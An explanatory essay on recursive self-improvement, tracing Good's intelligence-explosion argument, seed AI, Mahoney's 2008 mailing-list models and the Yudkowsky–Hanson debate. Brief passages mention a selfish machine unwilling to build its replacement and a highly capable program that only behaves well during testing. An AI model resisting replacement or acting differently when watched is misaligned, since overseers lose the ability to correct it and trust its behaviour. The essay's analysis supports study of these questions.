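# Recursive self-improvement: the models proposed around 2008 and how they differ from natural selection

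## What recursive self-improvement meant before 2008

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a system could improve itself, or build a better successor, and that the result would be better at making the next improvement. Writers on machine intelligence usually have in mind a computer program that understands programming well enough to rewrite its own code, and that understands programming better after the rewrite. The idea dates from around 1960. In 2008, people on mailing lists and blogs argued at length about what the phrase meant, whether anyone had a working model of the process, and whether it was really different from evolution.

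### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form over several attempts. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture at IBM, predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described the steps leading to that point. Engineers would first build a machine with no more innate potential than a lizard. A far larger budget would then probably get them to the level of a human baby, and a little more money would get them to the level of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

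Good saw two ways this could fail. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. A selfish machine also might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting such a machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The idea has therefore been ambiguous from the start between a machine altering itself and building a successor, and most later writers have used "self-improvement" for both.

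The version that people still quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is very short. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the step that Good skipped, which is the fourth one below:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
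3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to that machine, to the one it designs, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

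The weak point is the step from one better machine to an explosion, because Good gave no argument that each gain in intelligence is enough to produce another gain of useful size. Suppose intelligence can be scored on a scale and the first machine scores 100. If its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the previous one, every machine is better than its designer but none reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10 percent better than the last, the fiftieth successor scores more than a hundred times as high as the first machine. Both sequences fit the five steps, but only the 10 percent sequence is an explosion.

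Chalmers isolated this as a separate "amplification premise" that once there is a machine more intelligent than any human, there will soon be one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) explains in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that Chalmers supports this premise with his "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Chalmers also pointed out a more basic assumption, that intelligence is one thing that an observer can compare across systems.

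Chalmers traces a related argument, about speed alone, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs that run on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits within four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would eventually stop this. The argument needs the researchers to become only faster, not more intelligent, so either it or Good's argument can hold even if the other fails.

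John von Neumann's intuition was that automata that build other automata have a critical size. In a passage published in 1966, which Yampolskiy quotes, he held that below this size each generation is poorer than its maker, while above it the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive". Unlike Good, he offered a claim about when one gain leads to the next, though he did not specify the critical size in that passage.

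### Minsky's "evolutionary process" and the seed AI

In September 1966 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Programs at the time could do this only for programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky predicted that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once programs have a real capacity for self-improvement. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage.

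Minsky's description of self-improving software, one of the earliest to become well known, oddly called the process evolutionary. A program that has a model of its own workings and can tell an improvement from a mistake is doing something biological evolution does not do. Minsky may have meant only that each change would build on earlier ones, but readers have confused self-improvement with evolution ever since.

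The term "seed AI" caused a similar confusion. In November 1999 Rob Harris, a member of the Extropians mailing list for people interested in radical future technology, wrote that the idea of a seed AI was analogous to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, objected that he had invented the term and meant something else by it, an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses its new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure with nanotechnology. Harris replied that he had met the term on a philosophy list and taken it for a fancy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, acknowledged that artificial-life researchers might have coined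 it independently with another meaning.

Three years later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) gave a more settled definition of a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky was by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small independent organisation. He described recursive self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He did not think that a simple program could bootstrap itself from nothing, because a weak intelligence is weak at understanding complicated systems, including itself. At first, a seed AI would work on small parts of its own code, using clear performance measures that the programmers supplied. For a long time its contribution would be minor, comparable to that of an optimising compiler (a program that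 makes other programs run faster without changing what they do). Later it might do a good share of the work while the programmers' creativity still drove nearly all the progress.

### Natural selection, breeding and genetic algorithms

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because heritable variants leave different numbers of descendants, with no one choosing the outcome. In *On the Origin of Species* (editions compared at Darwin Online), Charles Darwin imagined wolves in a hard season, when deer had become more common or slower prey scarcer. The swiftest and slimmest wolves would have the best chance of surviving, provided that they stayed strong enough to bring down their prey. No one measures the wolves' speed. Which of them leave cubs depends on the deer, the winter and the other wolves, and speed may stop mattering if the deer disappear.

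Darwin compared natural selection to the breeding of greyhounds. A breeder who wants faster dogs mates the fastest ones, which Darwin called methodical selection. The breeder decides which dogs reproduce and has a goal for the breed. Darwin also described an intermediate case, where owners keep their best dogs and change the breed without intending to. He called this unconscious selection.

A genetic algorithm is something like methodical breeding inside a computer. Say a programmer wants a simulated animal that runs fast. The program starts with a few hundred random body plans, each a list of numbers for things like leg length and muscle timing. It puts each animal in a simulated world for ten seconds and scores it using a rule called the fitness function, which in this case could be the distance covered divided by ten seconds. Then it deletes the low scorers, copies the high scorers with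 small random changes, perhaps splices pairs of them together, and repeats the process.

By writing that scoring rule, the programmer indirectly decides which simulated animals reproduce. If the trial lasted one second instead of ten, a very tall animal that merely fell forward might beat every animal that took a step. The program would then fill up with tall animals falling over, because it had no way to detect that they weren't running. The word "fitness" also means different things in biology and computing. A biologist calls a wolf fit because it left many descendants, whereas in a genetic algorithm the score comes first and determines how many descendants a candidate gets.

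The animals in these cases do not choose the standard by which they succeed or fail. A faster wolf is also no better at producing still faster wolves, so its speed does not feed back into the making of improvements. This may not hold for everything that evolves. In 2006 the AI researcher Eric Baum argued that evolution also "evolves to evolve better". Yudkowsky (2006) quoted and disputed his message in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*.

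### Three grades of self-change

Yampolskiy gave the clearest classification of the terms some years after the 2008 debate. He divided self-modifying programs into three levels according to what the modification accomplishes.

Self-modification changes a program's code without changing its underlying method or making it better at anything. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to evade detection software, and companies scramble their own code to make it harder to copy.

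Self-improvement, which Yampolskiy also called weak self-improvement, raises performance by tuning. He put genetic algorithms in this category, though they fit a little loosely, since in the running example the simulated animals improve while the program that varies and scores them never changes. He emphasized that such processes usually make large gains early, then rarer and smaller ones. His best illustration is a program that makes other programs faster and that someone then runs on its own code. It might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. This program does work on itself, so that is evidently not enough for recursive self-improvement.

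Recursive self-improvement also requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Such a system could replace its original method with a very different one, more than once, and each version would be better than the original at improving later versions. Simply adding hardware does not qualify, because a system that buys more memory performs better without learning anything about improvement. A system that engineers a faster kind of memory may qualify. Yampolskiy treated human scientists who use better software to build better AI as a separate case. He thought this was not really self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves stayed the same. In 2015 he knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

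Yampolskiy wrote that a true recursive self-improver should escape diminishing returns, with its improvements growing more substantial over time. Good had given no argument that gains would grow this way. If growing gains are part of the definition, a program that redesigns itself ten times with shrinking benefit does not qualify, and one could not recognise a real example from its first few steps. Yampolskiy also acknowledged that improvement is harder to judge in a general-purpose program. One can measure whether a new version of a single-task program is faster or more accurate, but a general-purpose program may get better at one thing and worse at another, and then someone has to decide whether the change was an improvement. He suggested intelligence tests adapted to machines.

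The phrase's meaning has not settled since. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, found that people agree only that it refers to some feedback from what AI models can do to how fast models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no humans. The METR researchers abandoned it as a technical term and measured the strength of the feedback instead.

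### Where the 2008 debate took place

SL4 was a mailing list that had grown out of the Extropians list. On 15 June 2008 Matt Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked its members for a simulation in which agents improve themselves without an outside fitness function. This requirement ruled out genetic algorithms. The replies went on for more than a week. Stuart Armstrong offered what he called "just a crude simplistic model", and Mahoney (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, answered with several models of his own and an objection to each. In a later reply under the same title, Thomas McCabe (2008) joined Peter de Blanc and Mark Nuzzolilo in discussing whether a machine can produce a machine more complex than itself. Mahoney also asked the AGI list, a forum for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), what the simplest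 system capable of recursive self-improvement would be.

The best-known part of the debate took place on the blog Overcoming Bias between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement", which the series *Rerunning the Sequences* dates to 1 December 2008, treats recursion as turning an improving process on itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published Hanson's and Yudkowsky's posts as a book.

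Very little of this reached academic journals. Chalmers, who took up the subject after being invited to speak at a 2009 conference, observed that Good's article was largely unappreciated although Good was an eminent academic. Later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute. Chalmers listed a few academic exceptions, including Hanson, and suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had put other academics off, which he thought was a shame.

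The informality was a drawback, since a mailing list has no referees and a definition could change from one message to the next. By September 2008 Mahoney had written a paper of his own. In a message quoted by a list member named Denis in *Re: A model of RSI*, Mahoney wrote that under the paper's definitions there was no difference between a program that rewrites itself and a simple program with a goal. He asked the list how anyone could meaningfully define recursive self-improvement, and he was willing to consider examples such as books on how to write books.

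## The view that a self-improving agent must judge its own progress

Matt Mahoney's 2008 definition of recursive self-improvement depended on who decides whether a change is an improvement. On 15 June, he asked the SL4 list for a model, which had to be a simulated environment in which agents become more intelligent, or better by "some appropriate measure", through their own efforts. He ruled out genetic algorithms, because their fitness function is "not of the agent's choosing", and simulations in which agents receive outside advice on how to improve. The definitions that METR compared in 2026 differ instead over how strongly ability has to feed back into further improvement.

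The agents could be much less intelligent than people, and they could modify their code in a simplified language chosen by the designer. Mahoney reasoned that if humans were close to building machines that improve themselves, someone should be able to simulate the process on a small scale, up to the limits of the computer running it. If nobody could, he saw little reason to believe the larger claim. An equation for growth would not have met his request. Hines (2009) later posted six such equations to the same list in *simplistic models of capability growth*, and none includes a test of whether the system has improved.

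Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. One in favour starts from his estimate that a person's genes hold about 10 million bits, while the brain they produce can learn about a billion. That is enough to memorise the genetic specification a hundred times over, so Mahoney concluded that no cognitive limit stops people from understanding their own code. The inference is rather weak, since someone can memorise a program in an unfamiliar language and still be unable to fix it.

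He objected that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. IQ scores rank people against a population, and on the usual scale fewer than one person in ten billion would score 200, so there is nobody to calibrate such a test on. He also argued that an agent able to "reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent" would already be that intelligent.

Testing can be much easier than producing, though, when there is a result to observe. A weak chess player, for example, can find out which of two masters is stronger by having them play each other. Mahoney's own candidate models are meant to exploit this difference.

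### Authority over the test and information from outside

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed a model to the list, complained that nobody had clearly defined what it meant for agents to figure things out for themselves. Mahoney answered on 20 June that the parent must have "sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". He conceded that this might be unachievable, because events beyond the parent's control might kill a child. On a strict reading, no physical agent meets this condition. For example, a computer's owner can delete a new copy that the parent program judged excellent. The condition is more useful as a measure of how much of the selecting the parent does compared with its surroundings.

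A system can meet Mahoney's requirement about authority without meeting the one about information, or the reverse. Simulated animals that a programmer evolves to run fast may receive no outside advice, but they fail on authority because the programmer chose the scoring rule. A program that sets and marks its own tests, and keeps whichever version of itself does best, has authority over the test but fails on information if it prepares by reading a library that people wrote.

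A program might have authority only to run a test that its programmer wrote and act on the result, or it might also choose the test. Mahoney seemed to require the latter in June, but by September he was asking for less.

### What Mahoney counted in September 2008

On 14 September Mahoney told the list that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program and drafted a paper with a formal definition. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that a program that rewrites itself gains only the use of the memory cells its old code occupied, a fixed number that stops mattering on large problems. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between pegs. The usual program for it keeps a constantly changing list of moves still to make, but the code that manages this list stays the same. Anyone who mistakes the list of moves for a program that rewrites itself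 is "watching the wrong program".

Mahoney agreed that one cannot distinguish code from data, so he needed a definition that did not rely on rewriting. On 16 September he tried to find one by sorting examples. He might count these as self-improvement:

- accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge
- books on how to write books
- software that helps people write software
- computer-aided design of faster computers
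- genetic engineering of humans for larger brains

He would not count machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, or economic development.

Mahoney's stated principle was that recursive self-improvement uses no outside information that was unavailable at the start. He explained that the agents carrying out the improvement must understand the goal, be able to calculate how well something meets it, and be able to check whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it. In the cases he rejected, the agents and the system they belong to have different goals. A teacher wants something different from a student. Evolution's "goal" (the quotation marks are Mahoney's, here and for the economy) is competitive fitness, whereas the animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive. The economy's "goal" is a complex organisation that can support a large population,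 whereas the people in it want money.

With Darwin's greyhounds, the breeder knows that the goal is speed and can measure it, but the dogs know nothing about the goal. Genetic engineering of humans belongs on Mahoney's approved list because people would both choose the changes and undergo them. Evolution also changes human genes, but no one is trying to produce the result.

The requirement about information fits the lists less well. Engineers who design faster computers test the finished chips, and those results were not available at the start. Someone who writes a book on writing learns from readers whether the advice works. Applied literally, the rule about outside information would remove both examples from the approved list. Mahoney rejected machine learning, presumably because of the training data, since he named no conflict of goals there and it is hard to see one in a program that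 learns to recognise faces. The requirement that agents know the goal and can test for it explains more of the sorting, and it is easier to satisfy than the June version. A program could meet it with a goal that its programmer wrote, as long as the program understood the goal and measured its progress itself.

Denis's reply of 12 October suggests why a ban on outside information might be a bad idea anyway. He described a method for solving any problem: find the shortest program that specifies the problem, turn it into an equivalent program that can run on the available computer, and run that. Self-improvement would then mean finding ways to carry out these steps with fewer computing resources. Denis thought the method was beautiful mathematics but hopeless in practice, because nothing can make it practical to find the shortest program for every possible problem. A machine could speed up the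 search by using knowledge about which problems occur in the world, which he believed were a tiny share of the mathematically possible ones. That knowledge would be outside information in Mahoney's sense unless someone supplied it at the start.

### Armstrong's handicapped agents

Armstrong's model used agents with an artificial limitation that they could remove. Suppose, for example, that a programmer restricts a game-playing program to looking three moves ahead when it could look eight. If the program finds the restriction and builds a copy without it, the copy plays better, and this improvement required no outside fitness function.

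Mahoney did not accept this as self-improvement unless the handicapped agents could tell whether their offspring still had the limitation. The program in the example seems able to do this by playing its copy and counting the wins. His other objection, that the agents can never exceed the level they had before someone handicapped them, is harder to answer. The programmer created the ability to look eight moves ahead, and the program only restored it.

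Armstrong more or less granted this. He claimed to have shown that very simple agents could improve themselves without evolution, and that there were approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He said the "big hole" was the connection between the two, and he thought only building such a system would settle whether the process could work at or above human level.

Mahoney doubted the measurements too. List members had suggested tests such as winning an election or making a blockbuster film. He objected that these tests rely on voters and cinema audiences, and that a large group is collectively more intelligent than any individual. No more intelligent group would exist to judge something that surpassed all of humanity together. His argument assumes that judges must be at least as intelligent as whatever they judge, and the example of the official with the stopwatch gives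 some reason to doubt that. Elections and box office results are flawed tests for a different reason. They measure popularity, and a candidate can win for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

### Duels between a parent and its copy

To avoid relying on a more intelligent judge, Mahoney turned to tests that are hard to pass but easy to check. For example, it is easy to check that two 1,000-digit primes multiply to a given number, but finding the primes from that number appears to be extremely hard. He also listed finding a set of integers that add up to zero, proving theorems that a machine can check, writing a shorter program that outputs a particular snapshot of Wikipedia, and winning at chess.

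In his chess model, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself and plays against it. The two agree beforehand that the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play chess very well. Since the changes are random, this looks a lot like a genetic algorithm, except that the agents agree on the test and run it themselves.

Mahoney found two flaws. First, a random change might produce a child that ignores the agreement and, for example, kills its opponent after losing its queen. A referee with the power to enforce the result would take some authority away from the agents. Second, even without cheating, the agents would eventually solve chess, perhaps by proving that perfect play always ends in a draw, and after that they could not improve. Programs now reach a similar limit long before perfection. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes agents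 that edit their own code and keep the versions that score better. Their progress slows or stalls once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure.

Mahoney proposed a duel over puzzles, because a test that can always get harder has no ceiling. The agent makes up problems whose answers are easy to check and which may or may not be hard to solve. His example was to find x such that A + x = B for random A and B, which takes only subtraction. The agent then makes a modified copy of itself, including its memories, and the two compete to the death. Without the shared memories, the parent could win with puzzles whose answers it had worked out beforehand.

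He thought this model might be simple enough to try in software but would probably fail. Most random changes do harm, so the average child is less intelligent than its parent, and he believed the duel would not detect intelligence well enough to compensate.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could happen. Suppose that 99 in 100 random changes make the child slightly worse than its parent and one makes it slightly better. If parent and child compete on a single puzzle, the better one wins 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 children, about 40 worse ones will beat their parents, while the one better child has only a 60 percent chance of winning, so the family line gets steadily worse. If each match covers 201 puzzles instead, a worse child wins only about one match in 500, and the better child almost always wins. Among the survivors, better children then outnumber worse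 ones by about five to one.

Given these numbers, the flaw comes from noise, and a longer match corrects it but takes more computing. Mahoney's deeper objection was about the puzzles themselves.

### Can an agent know that its puzzles are hard?

Mahoney wrote in June that "there are no provably hard problems". People believe a problem is hard only because many others have tried and failed to solve it, so an agent that solves it has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than that group. Recursive self-improvement would require the agent to keep improving beyond the group's level, and Mahoney saw no test that could establish this.

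The claim is false as he first put it. Computer scientists proved decades ago that some problems take exponential time, meaning that the work grows very rapidly as the problem gets larger. One is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in a version of chess that extends to boards of any size. But that problem is of little use for a duel, because no one knows a quick way to check the answer. The result of a single game doesn't show that the winner could have forced a win against every possible defence.

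In a September message to the AGI list, Mahoney (2008) made a narrower claim. He knew of many problems whose answers are easy to check that people believe are hard to solve, but none that anyone had proved to be hard. This is still true in December 2026. Proving that even one such problem has no efficient method of solution would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

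In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related belief about hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reported that month on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy every condition on a list, or to establish that there are none. Each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis allowed for faster methods but held that, in the worst case, each added variable would always multiply the work by at least some fixed factor greater than one. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n).

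That is only a little slower than exponential growth. If one takes natural logarithms and ignores constants, the work grows by an average factor of about 1.46 per variable for a puzzle with a thousand variables and 1.31 for one with a million. This factor keeps falling towards 1 as puzzles get larger, which contradicts the hypothesis. But the total work still grows faster than any polynomial, so the refutation does not settle P versus NP.

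The episode supports Mahoney's account of where such beliefs come from. Researchers had no proof of the hypothesis and relied on it partly because years of work had produced nothing faster. The episode matters less for a duel between two actual programs. A method that is faster on sufficiently large puzzles doesn't make it easy to solve a thousand-variable puzzle that neither program could solve before October. The duel requires puzzles that one program can solve and the other can't, and the programs can find those by trying them.

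Mahoney wanted a proof because he was considering improvement far beyond a few hundred rounds. In the September message, he required that a problem stay hard "when scaled to arbitrarily high levels of intelligence". An agent needs an endless supply of tests to improve without limit, but far fewer to become ten times better.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would not have satisfied Mahoney, because a type of problem can be hard in general while many examples of it are trivial. One such problem is to find integers in a given set that add up to zero. A set of only positive numbers has no solution, however large it is, and in a set that contains both 1 and −1, those two are a solution. An agent that picked puzzles carelessly would often pick easy ones like these. He gave a similar warning about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Provably, no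 method answers it for every program, but for many programs the answer is easy to find.

From this he concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. His own example of the primes suggests otherwise. A simple program can pick two large primes at random and multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. So it can take very little intelligence to produce a puzzle that appears hard, though it may take a great deal to be certain that no shortcut exists. As Mahoney pointed out, the mathematician Peter Shor found such a shortcut for factoring, but it needs a quantum computer.

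The argument is better in the September message. More intelligent agents will notice subtler shortcuts, so whoever sets the puzzles has to become more intelligent to avoid them. The duel rewards agents for solving puzzles but not for setting good ones. After enough rounds, the family line might consist of experts at exploiting flaws in badly chosen puzzles. A designer could try to fix this by also rewarding an agent for each puzzle that it can answer and its opponent can't, and programs that set their own problems now exist. Mahoney did not consider this fix in the June or September messages.

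The later replies in the June thread, from Peter de Blanc and McCabe, were about complexity and did not take up the duels.

### What would follow if only evolution were left

Mahoney's September message to the AGI list was a reply to Rene de Visser, who had proposed measuring intelligence by efficiency. De Visser's formula took a system's output, subtracted the resources it used, and divided the result by those resources. Mahoney answered with a one-line program that prints the word "paperclip" forever. It produces huge amounts of text using almost no resources, so by this formula it would count as highly intelligent.

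The formula needs a way to tell useful output from useless output, and Mahoney thought people cannot define usefulness above their own level of intelligence. He considered a measure by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages the reward an agent would earn across environments that random programs generate. It isn't capped at human intelligence, but it doesn't identify which environments matter. Above the human level, he trusted only tests by systems more complex than a single human brain. He knew of two: the economy, which measures intelligence in dollars, and evolution, which measures it in descendants. He counted neither as self-improvement. He had asked three mailing lists for a model in which "the parent and not the environment" sets the goal and measures progress, and as far as he knew there was none.

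Mahoney had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in an earlier message to the AGI list, in which he asked what the simplest self-improving system would be. He described two ways for a program to produce better copies of itself. It could make intelligent changes, as a programmer does when rewriting a line of code, or make random ones and compensate for the failures by reproducing faster. He compared these strategies to slow reproduction in humans and fast reproduction in insects and bacteria. He then cited a 2006 proof by Legg, which he took to show that an agent cannot predict a system more complex than itself. A parent therefore can't know in advance how a more complex child will turn out. It has to build the child to find out, and some children will be worse. Mahoney concluded that recursive self-improvement is an evolutionary algorithm.

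That conclusion treats all trial and error as evolution, which Mahoney's later definition does not. In 2008 he offered the chess duel, which consists of random changes and trials, as a possible model of non-evolutionary improvement because the agents apply the test themselves. A parent that builds ten children, tests them by its own standard and keeps the best is experimenting, but the parent makes the selection rather than its environment. Even if Legg's proof has the consequence Mahoney drew from it, it shows only that the parent must run tests, not who must set them.

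Mahoney thought the answer mattered a great deal for "friendly AI", the term then used for AI that is good for humans and remains so as it becomes more capable. If self-improvement is possible in his sense, the designers have to make the first version friendly and keep its goal stable through every later change, which he called "a very hard problem". If it is not possible, he wrote, friendliness is impossible too, because intelligence will be "a strictly evolutionary process". He did not spell out his reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. When the environment determines which programs survive, programs spread if their goals help them survive and make copies, whatever their designers wanted.

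Greyhounds are a counterexample to this as it stands. The dogs do not judge their own progress, so they are not improving themselves, but a breeder who wants them to be gentle can select for gentleness in every generation. A human tester could do the same with programs. Mahoney would presumably reply that the tester eventually meets a program too intelligent to judge. How soon that happens probably depends on what the tester wants to measure. People can use a machine to check a proof that no human could have found, so they could keep selecting for mathematical ability well beyond their own level. They have no comparable way to check whether a program that intelligent is friendly or only behaves well during testing.

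## The view that the improving process must itself improve

Mahoney asked who decides that a change is an improvement. In the same year, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether the process that makes the improvements also improves. In Mahoney's chess duel, the programs choose and run their own test, but the winner of the thousandth round still copies itself with random changes, just as the first program did. It plays much better chess but is no better at producing chess players, so the duel is not recursive by Yudkowsky's standard.

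### What stays fixed in evolution and in human history

Yudkowsky's account starts from the idea of an optimization process, his term for anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a car. If someone jumbled its parts at random, the result would almost certainly not roll. Cars exist because people can search a huge number of possible arrangements and find one of the few they want. Natural selection also produces very improbable objects, such as cats, although it selects only for whatever copies itself more efficiently. Yudkowsky admitted that describing either process in terms of preferences was approximate, since neither evolution nor people have fully consistent ones.

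An optimization process has a method and products. The method of natural selection is a short cycle in which organisms mutate, reproduce, and survive or die. This cycle produced cats, which are far more complicated than it is, but a better cat does not change the cycle. People have likewise produced all of science and technology with brains that have the same main parts as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky called the unchanging method a "protected" level. Progress may still accelerate, because the products can build on one another.

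Natural selection works much more slowly than a human programmer. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, estimated that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

An improving process is not completely protected from change by its own products. Sexual reproduction evolved, and then changed how evolution works by adding mating and the recombination of genes to the cycle. Writing and science changed how people think. Yudkowsky thought such changes were important enough to mark the major epochs of history, but shallow compared with redesigning a brain, since telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not make them scientists.

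A program that understood all its own code and could rewrite it would have no protected level of this kind. The laws of physics would stay fixed, but they are not part of the search for improvements. A weak program, however, would gain as little from access to its code as a chimpanzee would from permission to redesign its own brain.

Robin Hanson tested this account against history in a June 2008 reply, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He reasoned that if changes of method matter most, the largest increases in growth should have come with natural selection itself and with human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found that history fit this prediction poorly. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were changes of method. Farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates about as much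 as the arrival of humans did. Writing did not cause farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers.

Yudkowsky answered in November that he had meant the speed at which new designs replace old ones, which need not show up in population or wealth. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more food will displace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, there will be about 9 percent fewer wolves. This is fair as biology, but it makes his account harder to test. Hanson asked what data could support the account if the historical record could not, and Yudkowsky replied that he needed it only for coarse predictions. The history of life illustrates the difference between a method and its products, but it gives little idea of how much a change of method speeds things up.

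### Five levels of work

In the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into levels. When people build a bridge, for example, these are:

- **Object level:** the particular problem, which is the bridge.
- **Knowledge:** facts that help with it, such as how gravity works.
- **Metaknowledge:** knowledge about how to find things out, such as mathematics and the scientific method.
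- **Cognitive level:** the brain circuitry that does the thinking, most of which people can't observe in themselves.
- **Metacognitive level:** whatever designed that circuitry. For humans this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers, at least to begin with.

Yudkowsky admitted that the boundaries between the levels were partly arbitrary. He cared most about the cognitive level, which he thought people underestimate because they can't see it at work. Someone who looks at a cup knows what they are seeing but not how their visual cortex recognises it. As evidence of how much this circuitry matters, he pointed to chimpanzees, which have different circuitry, and to older AI programs that contained many hand-written facts but could do almost nothing with them.

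Yudkowsky used "recursion" for what happens when someone gives an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. Suppose someone asks a sophisticated AI to write a chess program. The AI uses its knowledge and its existing way of thinking to produce one. Then someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is also an object-level problem, but the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If it finds a better one, it can install it and do its next piece of work with a better memory. The AI has taken over the design of its own circuitry, so the metacognitive level and the object level have become the same.

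Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked in the comments what would make a new memory algorithm "better", since it might store memories well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know which of its other tasks depend on memory, and could judge the algorithm by how much it helped with them. This is also an answer to Mahoney's question about the test, because the AI would judge changes to its parts by its own overall goals.

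Mahoney and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Mahoney was willing to include books on how to write books, but Yudkowsky considered such a book metaknowledge, which doesn't change the design of the reader's brain. Genetic engineering for larger brains, also on Mahoney's list, would change that design. Yudkowsky expected it to bring slow returns, partly because people understand so little about how genes shape brains and partly because each generation takes about 18 years to grow up. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, objected that culture and machines are already part of how people think, so humanity has been improving itself for a long time.

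### Cascades, cycles and insights

Yudkowsky explained the speed of an optimization process by three factors: how many good improvements lie within easy reach, how much computing power or how many trials are available to look for them, and how well the process uses those resources. Farming, for instance, left human brains unchanged but greatly increased the number of people who could have ideas. Progress can therefore jump while the method stays fixed, and *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three ways this can happen.

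A cascade occurs when one improvement opens the way to a different one. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky guessed that a cascade had also separated humans from chimpanzees. Perhaps modelling other individuals made human ancestors better at modelling themselves, which helped with language, and language made it more valuable to outwit rivals. This could have happened without natural selection speeding up, as long as a series of easy improvements lay close together.

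In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its next input. One example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k, and in Fermi's reactor it reached 1.0006. At that value the reaction doubles in about 1,155 generations of neutrons, while at 0.9994 it halves in about the same number, so a difference in k of roughly a tenth of one percent separates growth from decay. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, and its intensity doubled every two minutes, growing more than 16,000-fold.

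The speed also depends on how long each generation takes. As Yudkowsky explained in 2013, about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrive late, and Fermi's reactor could not have sustained itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that must wait for a new chip factory before each improvement will grow much more slowly than one that gets the same return from editing its code.

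Yudkowsky acknowledged a limit to the analogy. Neutrons are much alike, but nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each round of self-improvement needs a new discovery, so k would at best be an average over very different events.

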